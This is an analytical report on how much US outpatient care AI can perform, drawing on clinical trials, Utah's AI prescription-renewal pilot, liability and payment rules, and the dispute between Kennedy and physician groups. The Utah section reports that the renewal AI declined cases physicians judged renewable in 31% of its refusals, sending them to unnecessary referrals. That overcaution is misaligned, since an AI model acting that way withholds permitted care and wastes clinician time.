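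### Choosing treatment

Researchers in Kenya ran a randomised trial to test whether AI advice on diagnosis and treatment leaves patients better off. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), included 9,691 patients at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers, mid-level practitioners who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without AI from April to July 2025.

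The tool, AI Consult, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the model compared the clinician's notes with national guidelines during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Patients never saw it, and clinicians could ignore the advice. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent a child home if the tool hadn't checked her work. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

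Overall, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, according to ReachMD, a medical education outlet. The difference was not statistically significant. But reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had used AI found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the AI group. That group also spent less on antibiotics.

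If the two groups were about equal in size, there were roughly 107 failures with AI and 97 without. A simple calculation puts the true effect of AI between 0.4 percentage points fewer failures and 0.8 points more. The real uncertainty is wider, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The trial therefore can't rule out either a worthwhile benefit, such as preventing a fifth of failures, or some harm.

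About 98% of patients had no treatment failure, with or without AI. Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so short-term outcomes might not distinguish an excellent AI system from a mediocre one. The benefits of a better plan for high blood pressure would also take years to appear, so a 14-day measure would miss them.

A care plan that looks better on paper may not be better for the patient, because a reviewer who reads only the notes can't tell whether the clinician missed something. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study designed to address this problem at two Nigerian outpatient clinics. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after AI feedback. Physicians at the clinics then saw and treated the same patients, and judged the plans without knowing which ones AI had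 helped with. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a further check. A similar study in American clinics would be far more useful for judging McKinsey's estimate than another set of puzzle cases.

Trials in clinics lag behind the technology. GPT-4o was already an old model when the Kenyan results came out, and a 2026 model would probably give better advice. But the clinician may still be too busy to read it, and the patient may still not take the prescribed pills.

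### Examining, carrying out procedures and following up

AMIE, MAI-DxO and AI Consult all depend on someone else to examine the patient. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that an AI scribe could pass on examination findings that the doctor speaks aloud, but this still requires a doctor in the room. They also suggest that a model could assess the patient through a device's camera, within the limits of a telehealth visit. That might work for a rash, but it won't find a lump in an abdomen.

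One of the narrow exceptions is software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor reading the image. American clinics have been able to use such software since 2018. A staff member takes the photograph, and the software checks it only for that disease.

AI is further from being able to perform procedures such as vaccinations, joint injections, biopsies, stitches and same-day operations. These require physical work, and none of these studies tested AI on them. If McKinsey counted such visits in its total, AI must do a larger share of the remaining visits to reach 16% to 22% overall.

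Follow-up looks much more promising, since much of it is reading numbers and answering questions. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) covers one such task, explaining data from continuous glucose monitors, the skin sensors many people with diabetes wear. Raters who didn't know the source scored 144 answers from an AI system and 144 from clinicians. The AI answers averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians' 3.58. The gap was widest for empathy, at just over a point. Raters flagged a major safety concern in 0.7% of ratings for both the AI and the clinician answers.

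These were written answers to set questions, and no patient acted on them. Follow-up also requires noticing when a patient has stopped replying or when a new dose is making them dizzy. Renewing a stable patient's prescription is simpler, and Utah has let an AI system do it for some drugs, but that permission doesn't show how patients fare.

### The argument for leaving the physician out

In all these clinic studies, a clinician stayed in charge of the patient. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that this arrangement may soon hold AI back. They expect AI alone to do better at cognitive medical work than physicians, with or without AI. Their essay appeared online in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association (AMA), in mid-August 2026, though news coverage of the dispute over Kennedy's remarks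 dated it to September.

They base the argument on a review of articles about AI in medicine published since January 2024. They conclude from these articles that generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians who rely on it get out of practice.

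Emanuel and colleagues cite data from medicine and other fields to argue that once AI is consistently better than people, people who correct it make the results worse. For example, if a doctor overrules the AI ten times and the AI was right seven of those times, the doctor has fixed three errors and introduced seven.

Their timetable is more cautious than their title suggests. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that they told readers autonomous AI would probably be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". Epocrates quotes their conclusion that better care from AI alone is "unsettling but seems probable" in the near future, and notes that physical procedures will still require clinicians. If McKinsey means that AI can already provide care autonomously, it is claiming more than some of the strongest advocates of autonomous AI do.

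Two of the four authors have business interests in the field. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist, and EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* identifies Neal Khosla as the chief executive of a health technology company. People who fund and run such companies stand to gain if hospitals and insurers accept care without a clinician, so readers have reason to check which studies the authors relied on and how they used them.

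John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, complained to *Wired* that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments, according to *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026). He sees potential in the tools only as part of a care plan that a physician governs. Whyte also has a stake in the question, since the AMA represents the physicians whom autonomous AI would replace.

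Whyte is right that simulations can't support a conclusion about the best medical care, but some of the evidence comes from real patients. The Boston study used blinded raters and found AMIE's diagnoses about as good as the doctors'. Emanuel and colleagues argue that human correction does harm when AI is consistently superior, but AMIE didn't meet that condition, at least with the models of 2025.

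Both sides can cite the Kenyan trial as support. Perhaps AI Consult gave good advice and clinicians didn't make good use of it, which would fit the argument of Emanuel and colleagues. Or perhaps the advice improved the notes without changing much that mattered to patients. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the essay, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argues for caution from medicine's long experience with quality improvement. He uses a standard scheme that separates the structure and process of care from its outcomes. By that scheme, the process of care improved in the Kenyan trial but outcomes did not.

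A trial could settle the question by comparing clinicians alone, clinicians with AI, and AI alone. Neither the Boston study nor the Kenyan one had a group in which AI treated patients by itself. AMIE wrote management plans, but the researchers kept them for grading and never showed them to patients or doctors.

### Which visits the evidence covers

McKinsey's "already" is fair for supervised care of adults with a single new complaint that isn't an emergency, which is a common type of visit. AI can take a good history and give the doctor a useful list of diagnoses. Whether that amounts to a fifth of the visit depends on the unit McKinsey counted. Neither the Boston study nor the Kenyan trial directly tested a whole visit without a clinician.

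Even for new complaints, the Boston patients were a favourable group for testing the AI. They were existing patients of the clinic, their main language was English, and they needed a laptop or desktop computer to take part. The analysis covered 98 patients, equal to about 7% of the 1,452 urgent visits on the clinic's schedule during the study. People over 60 made more than half of those visits, but the participants were younger. Supervisors noticed that older patients took longer because they typed slowly and had long lists of drugs and past illnesses.

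A typical patient at many outpatient clinics may have three chronic conditions and take drugs that interact. AI answers questions about glucose data well, but these are a small part of such a patient's care. Emanuel and colleagues count the management of chronic disease among the tasks at which AI already competes with physicians, but a convincing test of that claim would have to follow patients for years.

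The Boston study also excluded children, pregnant patients and people seeking mental health care, so its results don't show what AI can do for these groups. For injuries and surgical aftercare, the main obstacle is the lack of a physical examination.

The largest gap is in evidence about patients who book a clinic visit when they need emergency care. Clinic staff had already screened the Boston patients for emergencies, and none of them needed to go to an emergency department. Google has trained AMIE to recommend going to one when necessary, but the study couldn't test whether it would do so for a real patient who mentions, halfway through a chat about heartburn, that the pain has spread to his arm.

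## What law, liability and payment allow

Law and payment would still limit the adoption of AI even if trial results improved. An AI system that never made a mistake could not legally prescribe a blood pressure pill in most of the United States, and a clinic that replaced ordinary visits with it could lose money.

### Who may diagnose and prescribe

Each state licenses its own health professionals and forbids anyone else from doing their work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Supervised care fits these laws because a licensed clinician still makes the decision, but most autonomous care does not. If McKinsey's 16% to 22% refers to autonomous care, AI can legally provide almost none of it today.

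At the federal level, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided that it doesn't analyse medical images and that the professional can check the reasons for a recommendation rather than simply relying on it. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. A tool that suggests diagnoses to a doctor can therefore avoid FDA review, but one that treats patients without a doctor would normally need it.

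The FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot by July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and had indicated that it would take a hands-off approach under the current administration. This gives companies room to operate, but a later administration could enforce the same law more strictly.

Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) describes a proposal by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel to license clinical AI much as states license doctors, because they think the FDA's rules for drugs and devices are a poor fit for general-purpose systems. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many such bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the software company Palantir.

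### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah suspends its rules for one company at a time. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can set a state rule aside for up to 12 months if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office can then grant two one-year extensions. Its first medical agreement was with Doctronic, a company that offers a free health chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors. Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to ask Doctronic's AI to renew their prescriptions.

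The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how an AI can renew prescriptions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI can send a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point.

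The list of about 190 drugs covers common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It contains no controlled substances, and Doctronic left out injectable drugs. The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose. The patient has to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

The agreement has three phases. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In phase two, physicians review every renewal afterwards, and in phase three they review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. Care is therefore supervised in phase one and autonomous in the later phases. Doctronic originally needed 250 reviewed patients to leave phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it now needs 250 filled prescriptions in each group of drugs and the office's approval. The office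 also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeats.

The change delays autonomy. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months, so the best-known American example of AI prescribing was supervised for at least that long.

Utah has since approved other pilots. August AI and Legion Health also renew prescriptions, with Legion covering psychiatric drugs. Nolla Health may diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams, and Expect Fitness may assess patients and guide them through physical therapy exercises. The last two come closer to handling whole encounters, but only for a very narrow set of complaints. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that two large Utah health systems, Intermountain and University of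 Utah Health, have joined the experiment. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, officials asked for help evaluating about 40 more proposals. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI.

Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, and any extension requires a decision by the office. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) still described the service as open to patients on November 19, at $4 a renewal.

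Even if AI prescription renewal succeeds completely in Utah, it might add little to the share of visits that AI can perform. Clinicians often renew prescriptions between appointments, so a renewal may not count as a visit, though it would count towards a share of clinician time or tasks.

### Results and criticism of the Utah pilot

Doctronic's physicians reviewed the first five months of cases. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of them, and the first reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician looked at cases where the first wanted more information, and at least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew.

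Out of every 100 cases, about two were renewals that neither reviewer approved and nine were unnecessary referrals to a physician. An unnecessary referral is a safer mistake than an unapproved renewal, but it uses up time that the system is supposed to save. The reviewers worked for the company they were assessing. Utah has since started an independent review, which Nonalgorithmic says relies on ten volunteer clinicians.

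From January through September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, or about a quarter, according to later data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 72%, since the larger total may include requests from people who gave up, failed the identity check or wanted a drug that wasn't on the list. But a company could truthfully quote either percentage as the share of renewals its AI can handle.

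In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. Doctronic reports no adverse events. Even if none of 600 renewals harmed anyone, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1 in 200, so the pilot is far too small to show that autonomous renewals are safe. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits, most of which the office planned to measure in later phases. Outside testers had found ways that someone might deliberately misuse the system, although the office thought the safeguards protected ordinary users.

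The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the pilot only after its launch, asked the state in April to suspend it immediately. Its members argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because a patient can stay on an outdated drug or dose for years if nobody reassesses it. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

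State officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), noting that physicians were still approving every renewal and that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch. Physician approval is a good answer for phase one, but the board was mainly worried about the phases after it. The office has since set up a working group with the board.

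Some drugs on the list, including levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, require regular blood tests. In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jaiswal and colleagues noted that nothing in the public documents shows that the AI can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. It can ask whether the patient has had the test, but a patient may not remember the result or know that it was abnormal. The system has a rule for referring difficult cases to a physician, but the rule doesn't help if the AI lacks the information that shows a case is difficult.

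Doctronic replies that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also weighs the advantages of health records against the information that clinicians nationwide routinely have when they renew a drug. Routine practice is a fair standard. An AI that asks eight sets of questions may well be safer than a hurried doctor who approves 30 requests at the end of the day. But that doctor can usually open the patient's chart, and Utah's pilot has no comparison group, so it can't show which approach misses more problems.

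### Who bears the risk when AI is wrong

A doctor who is allowed to use AI can still be sued for malpractice. To win, the patient has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would do in the circumstances, and that this caused harm.

Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, argues that this test discourages doctors from following AI when it disagrees with normal practice. As Littrell reports, he reasons that if a patient is harmed after a doctor follows such advice, the doctor has by definition departed from the standard of care. If the patient does well, there is no damage and no lawsuit, so the doctor gets no legal benefit from the better choice.

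Suppose an AI recommends an unusual drug that works better than the usual one for 90 patients in 100 and harms the other ten. The doctor who prescribes it could face ten lawsuits. A doctor who prescribes the usual drug to the same 100 patients can defend each prescription as standard practice, even if more of the patients have bad results. Anderson expects this difference in legal risk to slow the adoption of AI in clinical care.

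The liability argument applies only when AI and accepted practice disagree. A doctor who lets AI write a note, or who follows its advice to give a standard antibiotic for a standard infection, takes on little extra legal risk. Much of the routine work in McKinsey's 16% to 22% is probably like this. Liability is a bigger obstacle to the gains Emanuel and colleagues expect, which depend on AI making better decisions than doctors.

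Anderson's "by definition" may also be too strong. Juries hear from experts before deciding what the standard of care was, and a doctor could call experts to defend the AI's advice. A doctor who ignores a correct warning from AI may also be found liable, because the patient's lawyer can show the warning to the jury. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello says courts haven't settled who is liable for AI errors, mostly because few people have brought such cases. Anderson, whose company pays when doctors lose, is therefore making an informed prediction.

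He also predicts that AI will eventually become the standard of care, but "piecemeal", at different times in different places. The incentive would then reverse, and doctors would need a good reason not to follow AI. Until then, the same advice could be safe for a doctor to follow in a large teaching hospital and risky in a small practice where few colleagues use the system.

In autonomous care, no doctor has chosen to follow the AI, so it is harder to say who should answer for a mistake. Utah requires each company to put a licensed physician's name on every prescription renewal and either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself. Patients keep their right to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also says in its FAQ that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are unchanged. But in its agreement with Doctronic, the state promises not to discipline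 a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, if that physician had no direct contact with the patient.

Jaiswal and colleagues found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any doctor-patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration, which keeps disputes out of court. TechTarget reports that Mello also found the contract unclear about the company's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients. The state has since listed clearer liability terms among its improvements to the pilot, and states in its FAQ that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

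### Who gets paid for AI's work

Insurers pay for much US outpatient care by the visit or procedure, and they generally pay licensed clinicians, so an AI system usually can't bill for a visit it handles alone. One exception is a billing code for software that detects diabetic eye disease. Doctronic avoids the need to bill insurers by charging patients directly.

The made-up clinic from earlier shows how this affects a manager's choice. It earns $14,800 a week from 100 visits, an average of $148 each. If AI handles 20 of the short visits and insurers won't pay for them, the clinic loses $2,000. The freed time allows ten more average-length visits, which bring in $1,480. The clinic then serves 110 patients instead of 100 but earns $520 less, before paying for the AI.

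The paperwork system performs no visits but makes room for 21 more, which bring in about $3,100 if enough patients want them. A clinic paid by the visit therefore has much more reason to buy software that helps its doctors than software that replaces them, even if both are equally good. If insurers paid the full $100 for each AI visit, the first system would bring in an extra $1,480 instead.

A clinic that receives a fixed monthly sum for each patient keeps that income when AI handles a visit, so using AI can save it money. This also gives the clinic a reason to send patients to AI even when they need a doctor.

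Payment dominated a debate among three doctors in November 2026 at HLTH, a health technology conference in Las Vegas (Health Data Management, *Doctors disagree on whether AI's time savings will reach patients*, 2026). Carolyn Jasik of the health technology company Verily hoped that AI would take over paperwork and bring doctors closer to their patients. Haider Warraich, a cardiologist who manages a programme at ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, asked what incentive a health system would have to use the saved time for longer conversations.

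Jasik conceded much of the point and blamed the payment system. She expected some patients to pay out of pocket for more time with a doctor, which would create two tiers of care. Ami Bhatt, chief medical officer of the wearables company WHOOP, proposed using AI to support patients between visits, which could leave more appointments for people whose conditions are getting worse. Both work for companies that would benefit from wider use of such technology. Neither offered a reason for a clinic paid by the visit to give patients more time, so Warraich had the better argument about the incentives clinics face now.

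The doctors also discussed how to pay for AI itself. Jasik thought a subscription might suit an autonomous agent better than payment per visit, because the agent is available around the clock. She was wary of paying an AI company according to the patient's outcome, because many other organisations contribute to that outcome.

Insurers also have reason to hesitate, because AI could increase total spending. The consulting firm BCG expects easier access to increase the total amount of care, as people check symptoms they would once have ignored. Axios summarises a report by the research firm PitchBook, which forecasts that AI will add a cumulative $5.9 trillion to medical costs by the late 2030s by producing more diagnoses and more demand. The report forecasts that costs will fall only after payment depends on outcomes. The dollar figure is speculative, but the mechanism is plausible because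 a shortage of appointments limits spending today, and AI available to everyone at once would remove that limit.

### How much clinicians and organisations use AI now

In a 2026 American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 81% said they used AI professionally, more than double the rate in 2023. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of the doctors in a November survey said they used AI daily. That survey was conducted by Doximity, an online network for doctors that also sells them AI tools.

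Records of use are better evidence than surveys, which depend on what people say about themselves. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study of 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence, a service that answers medical questions. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and they sent it 270 million queries in that time. About 52% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, especially treatment, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about areas outside their specialty.

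That averages about 280 queries per clinician over two and a half years, or roughly two a week. The recent rate must be higher, because most users joined late in the period. The study covers only one product, and it doesn't show whether the answers changed what clinicians did or how their patients fared.

Organisations have been slower to build AI into their work. In McKinsey's survey of healthcare leaders, half reported using generative AI, but only 19% had implemented AI agents for multi-step work, and another 51% were testing them. Only 1% had no plans for agents, and every organisation had at least some plans for generative AI. Leaders most often named integration with existing systems as the barrier to wider use, while 43% named risk and safety.

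KPMG, another consulting firm, got a much lower figure when it asked 100 healthcare chief executives how far AI had changed their organisation as a whole. According to ICT&health's *KPMG* (2026), 2% said they had fully scaled AI across their main work with measurable benefits. Another 52% had deployed it in several areas with some good results, and 41% were experimenting or using it selectively. The 2% is a weak estimate for the United States because it represents two people and the survey covered 12 markets, but it fits McKinsey's finding that buying AI is easier than reorganising work around it.

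These percentages are shares of people or organisations, not of care, so they cannot be used to confirm or refute the 16% to 22% estimate. A comparable measure of adoption would be the share of visits, hours or tasks that AI actually performs. Utah's figures are closer to that measure and total fewer than 600 renewals in nine months.

### More patients or fewer doctors

Pifer Parduhn heard experts at HLTH predict two futures for primary care. Adam Oskowitz, co-founder of Doctronic, has described the one in which doctors keep their jobs. He expects AI to order routine tests and interpret the results, so that a doctor can manage thousands more patients than now.

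In the KPMG survey, 91% of the chief executives also expected their workforce to grow over the next three years. That figure covers all staff, and executives may be reluctant to predict job cuts, but it is hard to reconcile with an imminent collapse in demand for clinicians. KPMG warns that saving time on notes doesn't automatically let a clinic treat more patients. If the clinic is short of examination rooms or nurses, the doctor finishes earlier instead.

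Ezekiel Emanuel, a co-author of the *JAMA* essay on autonomous AI, told Axios that AI will "absolutely" displace some doctors. BCG advises hospitals to ask which patients need to see a physician, and to test their building plans against scenarios in which AI handles 20% or 40% of current volume. The lower scenario is close to McKinsey's range, but BCG offers it as an exercise, not an estimate. The Cicero Institute's health policy director thinks doctors resist medical AI mainly because they fear for their incomes.

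Which view is right depends largely on how much demand grows. If McKinsey counted visits and AI took over its full share of them, total visits would have to rise by 19% for clinicians to keep as many as they have now if AI handled 16% of all visits, or by 28% if it handled 22%. Clinicians would need a smaller increase to stay equally busy if AI took mainly short visits. In the made-up clinic, AI took 20% of visits but only 10.5% of clinicians' time, so about 12% more work would keep them as busy as before.

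Much of that growth in demand could come from patients who can't get care now because of shortages, but the new demand may not reach doctors. If most of it consists of minor questions late at night, AI will handle it, and clinicians will still lose the visits that AI took over. They will gain work if AI finds illnesses that need an examination, a procedure or years of treatment.

Over the next few years, AI will probably lead doctors to see more patients rather than reduce the number of doctors. Licensing laws keep a clinician in charge of most decisions, and clinics that are paid by the visit earn more if they fill the time AI frees with more appointments. These rules protect doctors' jobs less in the long run, because legislators and insurers can change them. Someone who started medical school in autumn 2026 will usually finish training in 2033 or later, and will spend most of their career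 under whatever rules replace the current ones.

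## How the figure bears on the dispute between Kennedy and physician groups

Kennedy's department includes the FDA and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, two federal agencies that write some of the rules limiting clinical AI. His opinion of medical AI could therefore affect what companies may sell and what Medicare pays for. Perrone (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*, reported for the Associated Press that Medicare officials had been talking to several chatbot companies, including the one behind Utah's prescription renewals.

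### What Kennedy and OpenAI said

On September 29, 2026, Kennedy appeared with Vice President JD Vance at the Make America Healthy Again Summit in Washington and said that AI can give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". According to Littrell, he argued that a patient's record can run to a thousand pages, which AI can review but a doctor with six minutes for the visit can't. According to Defend Public Health's *Whopper of the Week* (2026), an opinion piece by an advocacy group that opposes him on this, Kennedy said his department wants Americans to have their full records on their phones and use AI to make sense of them.

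Kennedy also made the political argument that AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" by letting them check the advice they get, and that public officials would no longer be able to tell people to trust the experts. His point about time doesn't depend on this argument, because a program that reads long records is as useful to a hurried doctor as to a patient who distrusts doctors.

Kennedy then said that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told him in a meeting that a doctor who diagnoses or prescribes "without at least checking AI" commits malpractice. Reports of the remark differ. In Littrell's version, Altman said this is already malpractice, while in Defend Public Health's, he thought it *should* be.

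Felipe Millon, who leads OpenAI's sales to government, had been more direct earlier at the summit, telling attendees, "It is medical malpractice not to get a second opinion from AI today." OpenAI sells the kind of product that every doctor who sees patients would need if he were right.

OpenAI and Anthropic sponsored the summit. Perrone reports that sponsors paid up to $300,000 and that many received speaking slots on panels with some of the administration's top health officials. More than a dozen other sponsors had business pending before the government. Robert Malone, a vaccine researcher who recently served on a federal panel under Kennedy, called the arrangement "classic pay-to-play". Tony Lyons, who runs the group that organised the summit, defended the sponsorships as a way to build a bigger movement. Glenn Cohen, a bioethics expert at Harvard Law School, was surprised that Kennedy,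 who is so suspicious of food companies, didn't see a similar risk that AI companies' incentives might diverge from the public good.

The sponsorship is a reason to treat Millon's sentence as a sales pitch until someone with no product to sell makes the same legal argument, though it doesn't make the remarks false.

### The physicians' statement

The AMA and five specialty societies responded on September 30 with a joint statement, published online as the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). The five societies were the American College of Surgeons, the American College of Physicians, the American Academy of Pediatrics, the American Academy of Family Physicians, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. "Augmented intelligence" is the AMA's preferred name for AI, chosen to stress that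 the software assists people.

The physician groups objected to the ideas that AI is inherently better informed than physicians and that physicians cannot be trusted to make clinical decisions unless they consult AI first. They wrote that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust". They described physicians as people who ask questions, understand each patient's needs, use professional judgement and take responsibility for the result.

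They also supported AI tools, writing that physicians have long embraced technology that improves care and that AI has "tremendous potential", provided that patient safety, medical expertise and the humanity of clinical practice guide its development and use. They thought setting doctors against technology doesn't help with that work. They named no one, but they were plainly responding to the summit.

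In their statement, the physician groups argued mainly that Kennedy's claim damages patients' trust, which does not show that the claim is false. Their use of the word "inherently" also makes the view they oppose easier to reject than the one Kennedy expressed. He was talking about a doctor with six minutes, and the same doctor with a free afternoon could read much more of the record.

Ezekiel Emanuel, whose *JAMA* essay predicts that AI alone will outdo physicians at cognitive work, told Perrone that Kennedy "obviously doesn't understand how AI works". Emanuel said that AI aggregates the medical literature and case studies, so its users are getting medical expertise. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, agreed with Kennedy that AI will give patients more insight into their health. But he expects it to reinforce medical professionals' recommendations, not the contrarian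 views that Kennedy often favours. A parent who asks a good chatbot about the measles vaccine should get much the same answer as a paediatrician would give.

Emily Hilliard, a spokesperson for Kennedy's department, replied that Emanuel was describing "one narrow use" of the technology. She said Kennedy wants people to understand their own health data, compare it with the evidence and make better decisions with their doctors. This goal is much closer to the physicians' position than the phrase "medical tyranny" is.

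Emanuel's objection counts against Kennedy's hope that AI will free people from experts, but not against the claim that AI could be "better informed" than a doctor. A system that draws on the whole medical literature could contain more medical knowledge than any single doctor has, because thousands of experts wrote that literature.

### Who cited the McKinsey estimate

The only known link between McKinsey's estimate and this dispute is Landi's October 2 article, whose headline described a physician backlash and an intensifying debate over medical AI. Landi probably included the estimate as background, to show that the question of what AI can do was already in the news.

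Kennedy, OpenAI's executives and the six groups do not appear to have used the figure, which is absent from the remarks Littrell quotes from either side. Kennedy may not have had the chance to see it, since he spoke on the Tuesday of the week McKinsey issued the report. McKinsey does not appear to have commented on the dispute, and no physician group appears to have commented on the estimate.

McKinsey's estimate that AI can do about a fifth of outpatient care doesn't back up Health Secretary Kennedy's view that AI is better informed than any doctor, because the two claims are about different things. Readers may still take the figure as evidence for his side when they see it in an article about the dispute.

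### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People on the various sides have made at least four claims about AI and doctors:

- AI can do a share of outpatient care (McKinsey, in Landi's summary).
- AI knows more than doctors (Kennedy).
- AI decides better than doctors (Emanuel and his co-authors, as a prediction about cognitive work).
- A doctor who doesn't consult AI is negligent (Millon, and Altman by Kennedy's account).

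McKinsey estimates how much US outpatient care AI can already perform. Kennedy and Emanuel compare AI with doctors, and Millon judges the conduct of doctors. None of their conclusions follows from the 16% to 22% estimate without further premises, some of which are much harder to establish than the estimate.

### From a share of care to better knowledge

The figure doesn't show that AI knows more than doctors, because performing a task takes only enough knowledge for that task. Pharmacists give many of the country's flu shots, but this doesn't show that they know more medicine than physicians. The figure also concerns only the care AI can perform, while Kennedy compared AI with "any doctor in the country", which includes the leading specialist in a rare cancer.

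Giving a second opinion is also a different job from the one McKinsey measured. Suppose the made-up clinic bought an AI system that gave an excellent second opinion on each of its 100 weekly visits. The AI would perform none of those visits, and the doctors would need extra time to read its advice. Kennedy could therefore be right or wrong whether AI can perform 0% or 22% of outpatient care.

Kennedy is right that a doctor can't read a thousand-page record during an appointment, and that argument is better than any he could base on McKinsey's figure. Reading a thousand pages in six minutes means reading almost three pages a second. Six minutes is short for an American visit, but even in the half hour that the McKinsey Health Institute assumes in its model of primary care, a doctor would have to read 33 pages a minute, which nobody can do.

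This implies that AI can take in more of a patient's record than a doctor can. It is better informed about the patient only if it has access to the record, the record is accurate and reasonably complete, and the doctor knows little that isn't in it.

AI's access to medical records is becoming less of a problem. Perrone reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both offer health chatbots that can analyse a user's records. Ensuring that those records are accurate is harder. If another clinic entered someone else's penicillin allergy in the file, an AI that reads every page will treat the allergy as real unless something else in the file contradicts it. The doctor may also have information from treating the patient for ten years, reading a summary before the appointment, or pressing on the sore stomach during it.

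Defend Public Health objects that information is only one element of care and that patients want providers who know them. That is a good argument against replacing doctors with AI, but a weaker one against getting a second opinion from AI, because patients can do that and still see their own doctor.

### From a share of care to better decisions

An AI can be good enough to do a job and still be worse at it than the people who do it now. For example, a clinic might accept any AI that makes the right decision in at least 95% of sore throat visits, while its doctors get 97% right. If an AI gets 96% right, an analyst would count these visits as care that AI can perform, even though the AI makes more wrong decisions than the doctors.

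McKinsey may have counted only care that AI provides at least as well as clinicians do. The estimate would then support the claim that AI matches clinicians, but only for that care, which is probably the easier part of outpatient care. For example, if AI were one percentage point more accurate than doctors on 20% of visits and ten points less accurate on the rest, it would be 7.8 points less accurate overall.

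Physician groups would also be making a mistake if they quoted the remaining 78% to 84% as the share of care that needs a doctor's judgement. Much of that care may need a doctor or nurse for physical work, such as examining patients, giving injections and closing wounds. AI could therefore make better decisions than doctors in every specialty and still be able to perform only a small share of care.

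Only studies that compare AI's decisions with doctors' can supply the missing premise. According to Perrone, several recent studies found that AI alone outperformed doctors on critical decisions, whether or not the doctors used AI, but most of these studies were simulated. When researchers watched patients use chatbots in real time, the patients often left out information the AI needed for a correct diagnosis, and the chatbots often gave both good and bad advice.

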